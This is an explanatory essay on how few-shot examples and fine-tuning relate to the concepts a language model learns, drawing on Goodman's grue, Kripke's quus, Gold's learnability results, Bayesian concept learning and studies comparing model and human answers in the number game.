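# Whether a few examples fix the concepts a language model has learned

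## What it means for examples to fix a concept

People often show a language model what they want by giving examples instead of a definition. Someone sorting complaints, for instance, may paste in five urgent ones and five that can wait, without defining "urgent". How can a few examples settle what to do with all the other cases? Philosophers have long asked this question about rules, and psychologists have asked it about children. Numbers are convenient for studying it because people agree far more about which numbers are odd than about which complaints are urgent.

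Here is a small prompt, a prompt being the text that a user gives the model to work from:

```
15: yes
39: yes
35: yes
41:
```

Most readers will look for something the first three numbers share and then check 41 against it. "Odd numbers" comes to mind quickly, and 41 is odd. But the first three numbers also all lie between 15 and 39, and 41 does not.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of human and machine answers in psychology experiments, describes a task in which participants saw 15, 39 and 35 as the outputs of an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of 11 people thought so. Three of the strongest models in the comparison (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2) each answered ten times, and they said yes all thirty times, on the ground that the numbers are odd. Wu and colleagues chose this item because people and models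 disagreed so sharply on it, so it doesn't show how often they disagree. Neither answer was a mistake, because the three numbers fit both, and something besides the numbers determined which answer each person or model gave.

### Two ways to give a model examples

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model's only task is to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) in a text. The model is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody labels this text with tasks or with concepts such as odd numbers. Developers usually go on to train the model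 to follow instructions, but it still computes a probability for each possible next token at every step.

The prompt above relies on this. After three lines that end in "yes" and a fourth that stops at the colon, the likely continuations are "yes" and "no", and whichever the model gives the higher probability is its label for 41. This is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt and asking the model to continue with a new case. The method became famous with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then, adapting a model to a new task had typically meant training it on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The paper found that much larger models did far better than smaller ones when given only a few examples in the prompt.

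In-context learning is the broader term for any change in a model's behaviour caused by the text in its prompt, without a change to its weights. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes following an instruction and even working out which noun a pronoun refers to. It describes the few-shot kind as inferring the relation that the example pairs share and applying it to a new input. For example, after "hello->bonjour" and "thank you->merci", the model should complete "goodbye->" with a French word. The word "learning" can mislead here, because the prompt has no lasting effect on the model.

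The other route is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on the same labelled numbers, changing its weights until the right labels become probable. The developer can then leave the examples out of the prompt, because their effect is now in the weights. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

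The same examples can teach a model different things depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, for instance that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on sentences that put the name first, then tested whether it could supply the name from the description. Accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning, but close to perfect when the whole set of sentences was in the prompt instead.

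Ghosh and colleagues got a different ranking with artificial languages, each a set of strings that a fixed grammar can generate. They gave the same sample strings to 18 open models by both routes. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, including ones that were almost grammatical. Fine-tuning mostly did better on new strings from the same language, and the two routes tied on strings from a different language. All these models are modest by current standards, and newer ones may well score differently. But neither route is always better, so a claim about what a model learns from examples has to include how the model received them.

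### Concepts and the hypotheses that fit

Here, a concept is a way of sorting or mapping cases, including cases that nobody has given as examples. "Odd number" sorts numbers into two groups, and "add one" maps each number to the next. The extension of a concept is the full set of cases it applies to. For "odd number" this is 1, 3, 5 and so on without end, and for "add one" it is every pair like 4 and 5, or 29 and 30. The examples given of a concept are nearly always a tiny sample of its extension.

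A hypothesis is a candidate concept that fits the examples seen so far. Here are four that fit the opening prompt, with the labels each would give to three new numbers.

| Hypothesis | 41 | 22 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Whole numbers from 15 to 39 | no | yes | yes |
| Numbers whose digits add up to an even number | no | yes | no |
| 15, 35 and 39 and nothing else | no | no | no |

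All four label 15, 39 and 35 correctly. If a model answers "yes" for 41, that rules out three of them. If it answers "no", those three remain possible, and its answers for 22 and 27 are needed to tell them apart.

The bottom row counts as a concept because it sorts every number, however contrived it may look, and stranger rules count too. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) lists some of the concepts that fit the single example 16, including square numbers, powers of two, even numbers, numbers ending in 6, "odds but also 16" and "97 and 16". Hardly anyone would guess the last two, but the example doesn't rule them out. More examples narrow people's guesses. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people think that powers of two almost certainly belong to the concept and that 23 almost certainly doesn't, but they still consider 24 possible. No list of examples,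 however long, reduces the candidates to one, as a short proof shows.

So a learner that labels 41 either way must be relying on more than the examples. It also relies on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the examples equally well. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's work on how learning systems select their biases). The term doesn't imply unfairness or error.

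In the experiment with 15, 39 and 35, people and models saw the same numbers, so the difference in their responses probably came from the assumptions each brought to the task. Wu and colleagues interpret the result as people hedging between a rule (odd numbers) and a resemblance (numbers in the teens and thirties), while the models settle on the first compact rule that fits. One item and eleven people are weak evidence for that interpretation, but the example shows what a difference in inductive bias looks like.

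Asking about every number in a range gives a fuller picture. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) did this with OpenAI's o1-mini. The model saw a set of example numbers and answered yes or no for each number from 1 to 100. This was done for 255 example sets and repeated ten times. For each set, how often each number got a yes shows the concept's extension between 1 and 100. When the set held only one number, such as 15 or 43, the model accepted little apart from that number. People given the same single number also accepted its neighbours, or a family such as the multiples of five. The hypothesis in the bottom row of the table is therefore fairly close to how a real model treated a single example. However, o1-mini is an old model by now, and it did switch to rules when given three examples.

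Inductive bias also depends on whether a model learns from examples through fine-tuning or in context. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to strings after each kind of learning. The probabilities were similar when the model had only partly learned the language, but became less so as more examples made it proficient.

### Three things "fixing a concept" can mean

Suppose the person who wrote the opening prompt had odd numbers in mind and wanted labels for the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Whether the three examples fixed that concept depends on what "fixed" means.

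Saying that examples fix a concept can mean merely that the model labels those examples correctly. This standard is easy to meet, especially when the examples are in a prompt, because the model can copy the correct labels. Every hypothesis in the table meets it.

Fixing a concept can mean that the model labels every case in the intended range correctly, here all hundred numbers. The range is part of what the writer intended, but nothing in the prompt indicates that it stops at 100 or leaves out fractions and negative numbers.

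Or it can mean that the model computes its answers with a rule that would extend to any case. For example, checking whether the last digit is odd works as well on a 500-digit number as on 41. A stored list of the fifty odd numbers below 100 gives the same answers as this rule for the numbers 0 to 99, but it can't classify 101. No one could tell from those hundred answers alone which method produced them.

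Early results on addition show that answering correctly over a range of cases is different from having a rule. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3, given a few worked sums in the prompt, got 100 per cent of two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and no more than a tenth of five-digit ones. The examples were enough for anyone who cared only about two-digit sums. But column addition works the same way at any length, so the falling scores are some evidence that the model had not learned that rule. Its mistakes weaken this evidence, because some came from failing to carry a 1. People adding by columns can make the same mistake, and it is hard to explain if the model was only looking up stored answers. GPT-3 is obsolete, but it is also hard to tell from other models' scores whether they have learned a rule.

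A model can even be right across the whole range it was built for and fail only when the question changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the type that underlies language models on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits well, including those in solar systems it had not seen before. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples in which the answer was the force on the planet. A model that used Newton's laws should have needed only a little help to get the forces right, but this network's forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between portions of the data. The test is somewhat indirect, since it measures how the network generalizes when it learns something new, and how it had computed the orbits must be inferred from that. But predicting orbits well plainly did not guarantee that the network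 had learned Newton's law.

### Making a concept or picking one out

It is still unclear where the concept came from. A large model's pretraining text contains a great deal about odd numbers, so the three lines of the prompt may only have pointed to a concept the model already had. A post from the Stanford AI Lab takes this view of in-context learning, and describes the model as using the prompt to "locate" a concept it acquired in pretraining. Alternatively, the examples may create a concept the model lacked, by combining simpler ones or in some other way. The model could give 41 the same label in both cases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which made the method widely known, did not settle the question.

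The same two possibilities exist for fine-tuning. It may teach the model a new concept, or it may only make an existing concept the one the model applies by default. The second possibility is easy to overlook because fine-tuning changes the weights, which can make it seem that the model must have learned something new.

Whether a model already had a concept or built it from the examples is also a separate question from how well it applies the concept. A model could already have a concept that fails on long numbers, or build one from the examples that works everywhere. The answer may differ between concepts. Three numbers might be enough to pick out "odd" for a model that saw the word many times in training, while the same model might have to build "numbers whose digits add up to an even number" from the examples.

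## Why any list of examples fits many concepts

Suppose again that the writer of the opening prompt wants a yes or no for every whole number from 1 to 100. An extension over that range labels each number yes or no, so there are 2^100 possible extensions, about 1.3 × 10^30. Each labelled example rules out half of those that remain. After k examples, 2^(100−k) are left, so the three in the prompt (15, 39 and 35) leave 2^97, about 1.6 × 10^29. Fifty examples leave more than a quadrillion extensions, and ninety-nine still leave two.

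Exactly half of the remaining extensions label 41 yes. Each one that does has a counterpart that differs only in labeling 41 no, and both fit the examples because 41 isn't among them. Further examples don't change this proportion unless one of them is 41. A learner that gave every extension the same probability would be as unsure about 41 after seeing the other 99 labels as it was at the start. If the range has no upper limit, infinitely many extensions fit any finite list of examples.

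The same pairing underlies the "no free lunch" results, which David Wolpert proved for learning from examples in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 15, 39 and 35 and must label the other 97 numbers. It gets each number right in half of the extensions that fit the three examples, so its average score across those extensions is 48.5 out of 97. A learner that looks for odd numbers and one that flips a coin both get this average.

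These results assume that all extensions count equally and that only unseen cases count towards the score. The first assumption is strange, because nearly all of the 2^100 extensions have no pattern that anyone could state briefly. Fewer than 2^50 descriptions are shorter than 50 binary digits, so fewer than one extension in a quadrillion has a description that short. People who write prompts usually have a describable concept in mind rather than one picked at random, so a learner that prefers describable concepts can get far more than half of the unseen cases right. The results therefore don't rule out learning from examples, provided the learner's inductive bias suits the concepts people use.

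### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty in 1955, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But an emerald first examined after t will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

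Number concepts of the same sort are easy to make. For example, "odd up to 40, and even from there on" fits 15, 39 and 35 but excludes 41.

Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on which words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and Goodman's second word, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A thing is therefore green if it is examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen. Goodman's solution was to rely on words with a long record of use in prediction, which he called entrenched. This preference is an inductive bias that comes from past use of the words, and the emeralds alone don't supply it.

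Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turned the difficulty on meaning. Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules, defined an operation called quus:

```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5       otherwise
```

Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant quus, which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit this claim. The number 57 is only for illustration, since everybody has some largest number that they have added. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

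Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion was absurd, but he asks what fact about the woman makes it false, since some fact should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also the right answer to her question if she uses "+" for addition, and the sceptic disputes only whether she does. He grants that she calculates perfectly and remembers everything she has ever done or thought.

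She might reply that she learned addition as a procedure, not from a list of sums. She was taught to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Kripke's sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if the heap was made from two heaps and either had 57 or more marbles. An instruction in words is therefore open to the same doubt as the examples it was meant to explain.

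Goodman and Kripke ask different questions, as Ian Hacking discusses in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993). Goodman assumes everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean, and asks which pattern we may project, or expect to continue. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone meant green by "green". In the opening prompt, the model faces Goodman's question because it has to extend the pattern to 41. Kripke's question is about the writer, who may never have thought about 41, and what makes it true that they meant odd numbers rather than odd numbers up to 40 and even numbers after that.

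### What could make it true that someone meant addition

One popular answer is her dispositions, meaning what she would say if asked. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in the same way she was disposed to say 125 before anyone mentioned 68 + 57. Her dispositions rule out quus as Kripke first defined it, which a list of past sums can't do. But Kripke then raises the threshold, so that quus agrees with plus for all numbers she could ever manage to add and gives 5 beyond that. Her dispositions are the same whether she means plus or this new version of quus.

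The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes how the argument continued. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions have no such limit. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break there without being a different sort of glass, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but nobody concludes that she already has the ability to be world champion.

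Mistakes are a problem for the view that dispositions settle meaning, even with small numbers. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. On this view, Smith means an operation that leaves out the carrying, and 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what people stably say in normal conditions, such as when they are not drunk or exhausted. That would deal with many slips. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't rule out someone who means a quus-like function and gets it wrong even when clear-headed. Ruling that out seems to require saying what the person means, which the theory was supposed to explain.

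Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, states the worry behind this more generally. What a word means has consequences for how someone should use it, whereas a disposition implies at most how they will use it. Philosophers still disagree about how much follows from that "should". But some distinction between correct and incorrect use is necessary, because without one Smith couldn't be wrong.

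Appealing to simplicity is a sensible answer to Goodman's question but works less well against Kripke. Addition is simpler than quaddition, at least in the vocabulary we have, and a preference for simple patterns is an inductive bias, often a good one. That preference can help an observer choose between two hypotheses about what the woman meant, but Kripke's sceptic wants to know what fact either hypothesis is about. The woman also doesn't seem to discover what she means by choosing the simplest explanation of her past sums.

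David Lewis argued in 1983 that the reason to prefer some concepts over others lies in the world, not in the observer. Some properties are more natural than others, in that their instances really are alike. Quadding does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, so it is less natural than adding and a less eligible meaning. On Lewis's view, when a speaker's use and dispositions fit both equally well, she means the more natural one. This picks out addition, even for numbers too long for anyone to add, but it is less clear whether the appeal to naturalness is justified. Boghossian can see no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties, such as charge, and mathematical functions. James Shaw has since defended a relative of Lewis's view that relies on everyday ideas of regularity and uniformity, which may avoid that objection. Even if Lewis is right, naturalness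 helps a learner only if the learner also happens to prefer natural concepts.

Kripke's proposal, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that settles what they mean. We may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with other people's in enough cases, especially the easy ones, and his mistakes look like ordinary mistakes. On this view Smith's 28 is a slip, while answering 5 to 68 + 57 is a reason to doubt that someone is adding. Teachers judge pupils this way. But a community is finite too, and some numbers are too long for all its members together to add. The sceptic can also ask why the community's standard is addition rather than another function that agrees with addition wherever people have checked. Boghossian and others conclude that meaning can't be explained in other terms, a position that Kripke considered briefly and called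 desperate.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies the appeal to community to machines. It argues that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. This reasonably explains why matching a pattern isn't enough. But language models may not fall outside every such practice, since developers correct their answers during training and users correct them afterwards. Even so, correction only supplies more labelled cases, and the counting argument applies to those too.

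### What endless examples can do

In 1967 E. Mark Gold worked out what a learner could achieve with an endless supply of examples. He was interested in how someone might learn a language from its sentences, but sets of numbers illustrate the idea just as well. The learner receives one example at a time, in an order that eventually includes every case, and guesses a concept after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit.

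When the examples come with yes and no labels, a simple method often works. The learner lists all the concepts under consideration and always guesses the first one that fits the examples so far. Every wrong concept listed before the right one mislabels some number, and the learner drops that concept for good when the number eventually appears. Only finitely many concepts come before the right one, so the learner must reach it, and then keeps it. The method works only if the learner can list the concepts and check them against examples, and the class of all sets of whole numbers is too large to list.

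Learning is harder when the learner sees only cases to which the concept applies, as in the opening prompt, where every label is "yes". Suppose the concept could be any finite set of numbers or the set of all odd numbers. A teacher repeats 1 until the learner guesses "only 1", which it must do eventually because that might be the answer. The teacher then adds 3 and alternates 1 and 3 until the learner guesses "only 1 and 3", then adds 5, and so on. If the learner always ends up guessing the finite set, it never settles on an answer for a sequence that lists all the odd numbers. If at some stage it never guesses the finite set, it fails to learn that set. Gold proved that no learner can succeed from positive examples alone on any class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

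Even Gold's positive result offers little help with a short list. It sets no limit on how long the learner may take, and the learner generally can't tell when it has arrived. Suppose its list puts "odd up to 50, and even from there on" before "odd". It will still succeed in the limit, since a number above 50 is bound to turn up. Until then it will give the wrong label to every number above 50. A different ordering would have given the right labels from the start, so what the learner does with three examples depends on the order of its list, which is an inductive bias. (A child who has heard people count only to ten is in a similar position, because a count that loops back to one would fit just as well.)

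### Networks with the same score

The training text of a language model is also a finite, though enormous, list of examples. Developers measure how well a model fits this text by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. They also compute a test loss on texts they kept out of training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* why a low test loss doesn't establish that a model has learned the right rule.

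Researchers trained small networks on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" and "aaabbb". Two rules together describe these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A string that begins with "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training or in a test on strings of the same kind. Given that beginning, the network could still keep the numbers equal by adding two b's and stopping. But it could do anything else without changing its loss, because the loss depends only on strings that occur.

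The networks kept the numbers equal in 43.7 per cent of such cases, averaged over twenty training runs. An untrained network never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more kinds of network, one with extra data chosen to encourage this behaviour and one with extra data chosen to discourage it. All three kinds reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal. The 43.7 per cent must therefore come from the inductive bias of the network and its training. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when even an unlimited amount of data can't single it out.

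Two models can prefer opposite labels after rare prompts and still get almost the same test score, even if nearly any prompt has some small chance of occurring in real text. Suppose that after prompts of a certain kind, the true frequencies are 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", and one model gives exactly these probabilities. A second model swaps the two probabilities but is otherwise identical. Each time such a prompt occurs, the second model's loss is higher by about 2.5 bits on average. If one text in a billion contains such a prompt, the second model's average loss per text is higher by 2.5 billionths of a bit, which is too little to notice in a test score.

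Reizinger and colleagues use this idea in a proof about in-context learning. They start with a model of a simple kind of artificial text, for which other researchers had proved that in-context learning works once the prompt contains enough examples. They then construct a second model whose probabilities are as close to the first's as one likes, but which gives the wrong answer after long prompts of examples. This is possible because such prompts are very rare, so changing the answers after them barely raises the loss. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would produce one. Large models do learn in context, and their low loss alone doesn't explain why.

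Two networks can also differ in how they respond to fine-tuning, even if they give identical probabilities for every text, because their weights can still be different. When a developer fine-tunes both on the same examples, the weights may change in different directions, and one network may need far fewer examples than the other.

### What a trained network will do and what it means

Once training is over, the network's weights are fixed. If the developer also turns off the random choice among probable tokens, each prompt has one answer, apart from small numerical differences between computers. We can run the network to see whether it continues "68 + 57 =" with 125 or with 5, or to get its labels for all the numbers from 1 to 100. The examples in the prompt fit 2^97 extensions, but the network with that prompt produces only one of them.

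So the puzzle doesn't apply to what a trained network will do, at least where someone can run it and see. But a network can take in only so much text at once, and some sums are too long for it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) makes the related point that correct behaviour near the training data doesn't establish that an expression keeps its meaning however far from that data it is used.

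The puzzle about meaning remains even if we have a complete record of the network's weights and outputs. Suppose the network answers 28 to 19 + 19. It could be adding and making a mistake, or correctly computing an operation without carrying. From the record we can tell that it produces 28, and perhaps how, but not whether 28 is an error. Kripke made the same argument about calculating machines. As Feser (2012) explains it in *kripke contra computationalism*, we can call an output a malfunction only if we already know which program the machine is running. But *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual definition of physical computation, arguing that it can be used to answer Kripke without assuming in advance which function the machine computes.

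For most practical purposes, the person using the model sets the standard for a correct answer. If that person wants ordinary sums, 28 is wrong, whichever concept the network has learned for "+". Kripke's sceptic could also question what the user means by "+", but users and developers generally agree about addition well enough to check the answers.

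## How prior assumptions let a few examples pick out a concept

A learner that gives all 2^100 extensions the same probability learns nothing about 41 from the labels of other numbers. But to almost everyone, "odd numbers" seems a far likelier concept than "odd up to 40 and even after that", before they see any examples. A prior expresses such preferences by giving each hypothesis a probability in advance. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities the learner should have after seeing the examples.

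### Bayes' rule in the number game

The usual illustration is the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum described in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). Someone thinks of a concept that covers some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few randomly picked examples of it, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and judges which other numbers belong.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the player considers only three hypotheses: even numbers, powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and powers of two except 32. All three fit the examples. The player's prior is 90 per cent for even numbers, 9.9 per cent for powers of two and 0.1 per cent for powers of two except 32. These figures are invented, but most people would agree that the last hypothesis is by far the least natural.

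The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so a random draw from them gives 16 with probability 1/50. A random draw from the six powers of two gives 16 with probability 1/6. If numbers can repeat, a concept with s members that contains all n examples has a likelihood of (1/s)^n. The likelihood is zero if any example falls outside the concept.

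Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability is called the posterior.

```
posterior of h =          prior of h × likelihood of h
                 ---------------------------------------------
                 the same product, added up over all hypotheses
```

After the single example 16, the products are 0.9 × 1/50 = 0.018 for even numbers, 0.099 × 1/6 = 0.0165 for powers of two and 0.001 × 1/5 = 0.0002 for the version without 32. They add up to 0.0347, and even numbers account for 52 per cent of that.

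| Hypothesis | Members | Prior | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 90% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Powers of two | 6 | 9.9% | 48% | 97.8% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The player initially considered even numbers much more likely than powers of two, but four examples reversed that. One example that is a power of two is 50/6, or about 8, times as likely under the powers-of-two hypothesis as under the even-numbers hypothesis. Four such examples are (50/6)^4, or about 4,800, times as likely, because only about one in 4,800 random draws of four even numbers would consist entirely of powers of two. According to the size principle, smaller hypotheses that fit the examples have higher likelihoods than larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

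The size principle also favours some very odd concepts. "Powers of two except 32" has five members, so its likelihood is higher than that of "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)^4, or about 2. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, a textbook treatment of the number game, explains that the absence of 32 from the examples is a small coincidence under "powers of two" but is guaranteed under the narrower concept. For "powers of two except 4 and 32", the factor rises to (6/4)^4, or about 5. This concept contains only the examples themselves, and no concept that fits them can have a higher likelihood. A learner that used likelihood alone would therefore never accept a number it hadn't seen.

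Only the prior keeps the version of "powers of two" without 32 from winning. In the table, the prior for "powers of two" is 99 times that of the version without 32, which outweighs the factor of 2 by which the examples favor that version. But if the player drew 26 examples and 32 was never among them, the factor would be (6/5)^26, about 114, and the version without 32 would come out ahead. A low prior can therefore make a concept hard to learn, but only a prior of zero makes it impossible.

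To judge whether a new number belongs to the concept, a Bayesian player adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. Of the three hypotheses, only "even numbers" contains 24, so the probability that 24 belongs is 52 per cent after the first example and 0.2 per cent after four. This step, called hypothesis averaging, lets the learner give a sensible answer before settling on one concept.

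### Where the examples come from

The size principle assumes that someone drew the examples at random from the concept, which Murphy calls strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks numbers without regard to the concept and then labels them. Every hypothesis that fits then predicts the labels equally well, so the posteriors in the table would stay at 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent after any number of examples that fit all three hypotheses. It would still be surprising that all four numbers were powers of two, but that would reflect how someone picked them.

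The assumption also matters in the opening prompt. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 but only 25 whole numbers from 15 to 39. If 15, 39 and 35 are random draws from the concept, they are 2^3, or 8, times as likely under "15 to 39" as under "odd numbers". If someone just happened to label those numbers, they favour neither concept. A learner who assumes random draws and still prefers "odd numbers" must have given it more than eight times the prior probability of "15 to 39".

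People who write prompts usually do neither of these things, and instead choose examples that come to mind easily or seem instructive. A writer who means even numbers might type 2, 4 and 8, and a reader who took these for random draws would find them almost 600 times more likely under "powers of two" than under "even numbers". Examples labelled "no" help, since "6: no" rules out "even numbers" however the writer chose it.

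### How well this describes people

Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to a concept. After the single example 16, most numbers got fairly similar ratings, though 8 was rated slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all the ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples, dropping below one half for numbers more than two or three beyond them.

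Tenenbaum showed that one Bayesian calculation can produce both the judgments in which people seem to follow a rule and those in which they seem to go by resemblance. His model has 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 are intervals, such as the numbers from 15 to 24, and 33 are mathematical, such as primes, multiples of three or numbers with the same last digit. The mathematical hypotheses share half of the prior equally, so each gets about 1.5 per cent, while an average interval gets about 0.01 per cent.

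When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" contains far fewer numbers than most other hypotheses that fit, so it gets nearly all the posterior probability and the answers look like they follow a rule. When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, many intervals of similar size fit, such as 16 to 23 and 15 to 24, and none is clearly more probable than the rest. Averaging over them gives probabilities that fall off gradually, because fewer intervals include numbers farther from the examples.

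The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version without the size principle and 47 per cent for one that always chose the smallest hypothesis instead of averaging. But Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses to resemble the groupings people make when they judge how similar numbers are, so the model started with something like a human prior. Its success supports an account of how people combine their prior with examples, but doesn't explain why they have that prior.

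"Powers of two except 32" isn't among the 5,083 hypotheses, so its prior is effectively zero. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, make the same criticism of Bayesian accounts in general. Researchers typically list the hypotheses by hand or write a grammar that generates suitable ones, which already excludes most of the concepts that fit the examples.

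A prior also depends on what the learner believes the examples are about. Murphy gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from an arithmetic rule, 400 seems a likely member and 1183 an unlikely one. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 seems likely and 400 unlikely. The prior of any reader who understands the words around the examples in a prompt must likewise depend on those words. A heading such as "Odd or even?" above the opening prompt would help settle the label of 41 more than several more numbers would.

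A language model can supply the hypotheses so that nobody has to list them by hand. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* describes a system in which OpenAI's Codex reads the examples and writes possible concepts in English. Codex then turns each description into a short program that lists the concept's members, so that the system can calculate a likelihood. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior fitted to human ratings, the system very closely predicted ratings left out of the fitting. It did much worse when the hypotheses were written in a programming language, even with a fitted prior. This suggests that the concepts people find natural are often natural to state in ordinary language, although the human data came from only eight people.

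Lepori and colleagues propose that language models may not compare separate hypotheses. When they gave small open models four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers, the models raised the probability of other members. To predict how the preceding words changed a model's internal representation of the last one, they averaged the representations of the four words and applied one fixed transformation, which strengthens some features and weakens others. For new lists, their predictions achieved more than 80 per cent of the best score possible without knowing the order of the words.

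If one transformation works for nearly every list, the models may have learned in pretraining which features usually matter for grouping words. This inductive bias would not require a list of candidate concepts. However, the lists were mostly of familiar categories, and a model might need something more flexible for a concept that nobody has named.

### Language models in the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn also compared o1-mini's answers with those of people and with a Bayesian model much like Tenenbaum's. On a scale from 0 (identical patterns of answers) to 1, people's answers differed from the Bayesian model's by 0.36 on average, and o1-mini's differed from the Bayesian model's by 0.56. Most of the difference came from o1-mini's caution after a single example. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

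They then varied the share of the prior that goes to mathematical rules rather than intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which leaves intervals no weight. The distances fell to 0.30 for people and 0.49 for o1-mini, so even with the best choice of prior, the Bayesian model described o1-mini rather poorly.

A version of the Bayesian model that ignores the prior and uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood described o1-mini better (0.42) and people much worse (0.66). After a single example such as 43, that hypothesis is the interval from 43 to 43, so this version accepts no other number, much as o1-mini did. But 43 to 43 is an interval, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that o1-mini gives intervals no weight. No one setting of the Bayesian model seems to describe both o1-mini's narrow generalization after one example and its use of rules after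 three.

The study also weakens the case that people use the size principle. A version of the model that ignored the sizes of the hypotheses was 0.33 from people's answers, slightly closer than the standard model but not as close as the one with the fitted prior. Tenenbaum found a clear advantage for the size principle, so the evidence is mixed.

The way the researchers asked the question may have contributed to o1-mini's caution. They gave it minimal instructions and encouraged a direct yes or no. A model that gives 17 a 30 per cent chance of belonging with 16 might reasonably answer "no" in all ten runs, and its results would look the same as those of a model that had ruled 17 out.

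The human answers were also yes or no, but they came from different people. If three people in ten accept 17, the average is 30 per cent, even if all ten are sure of their answers. Some of what looks like hedging may therefore be disagreement between people. Repeated runs of one model vary less. Across the experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 per cent as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 per cent and Claude Opus's 10 per cent.

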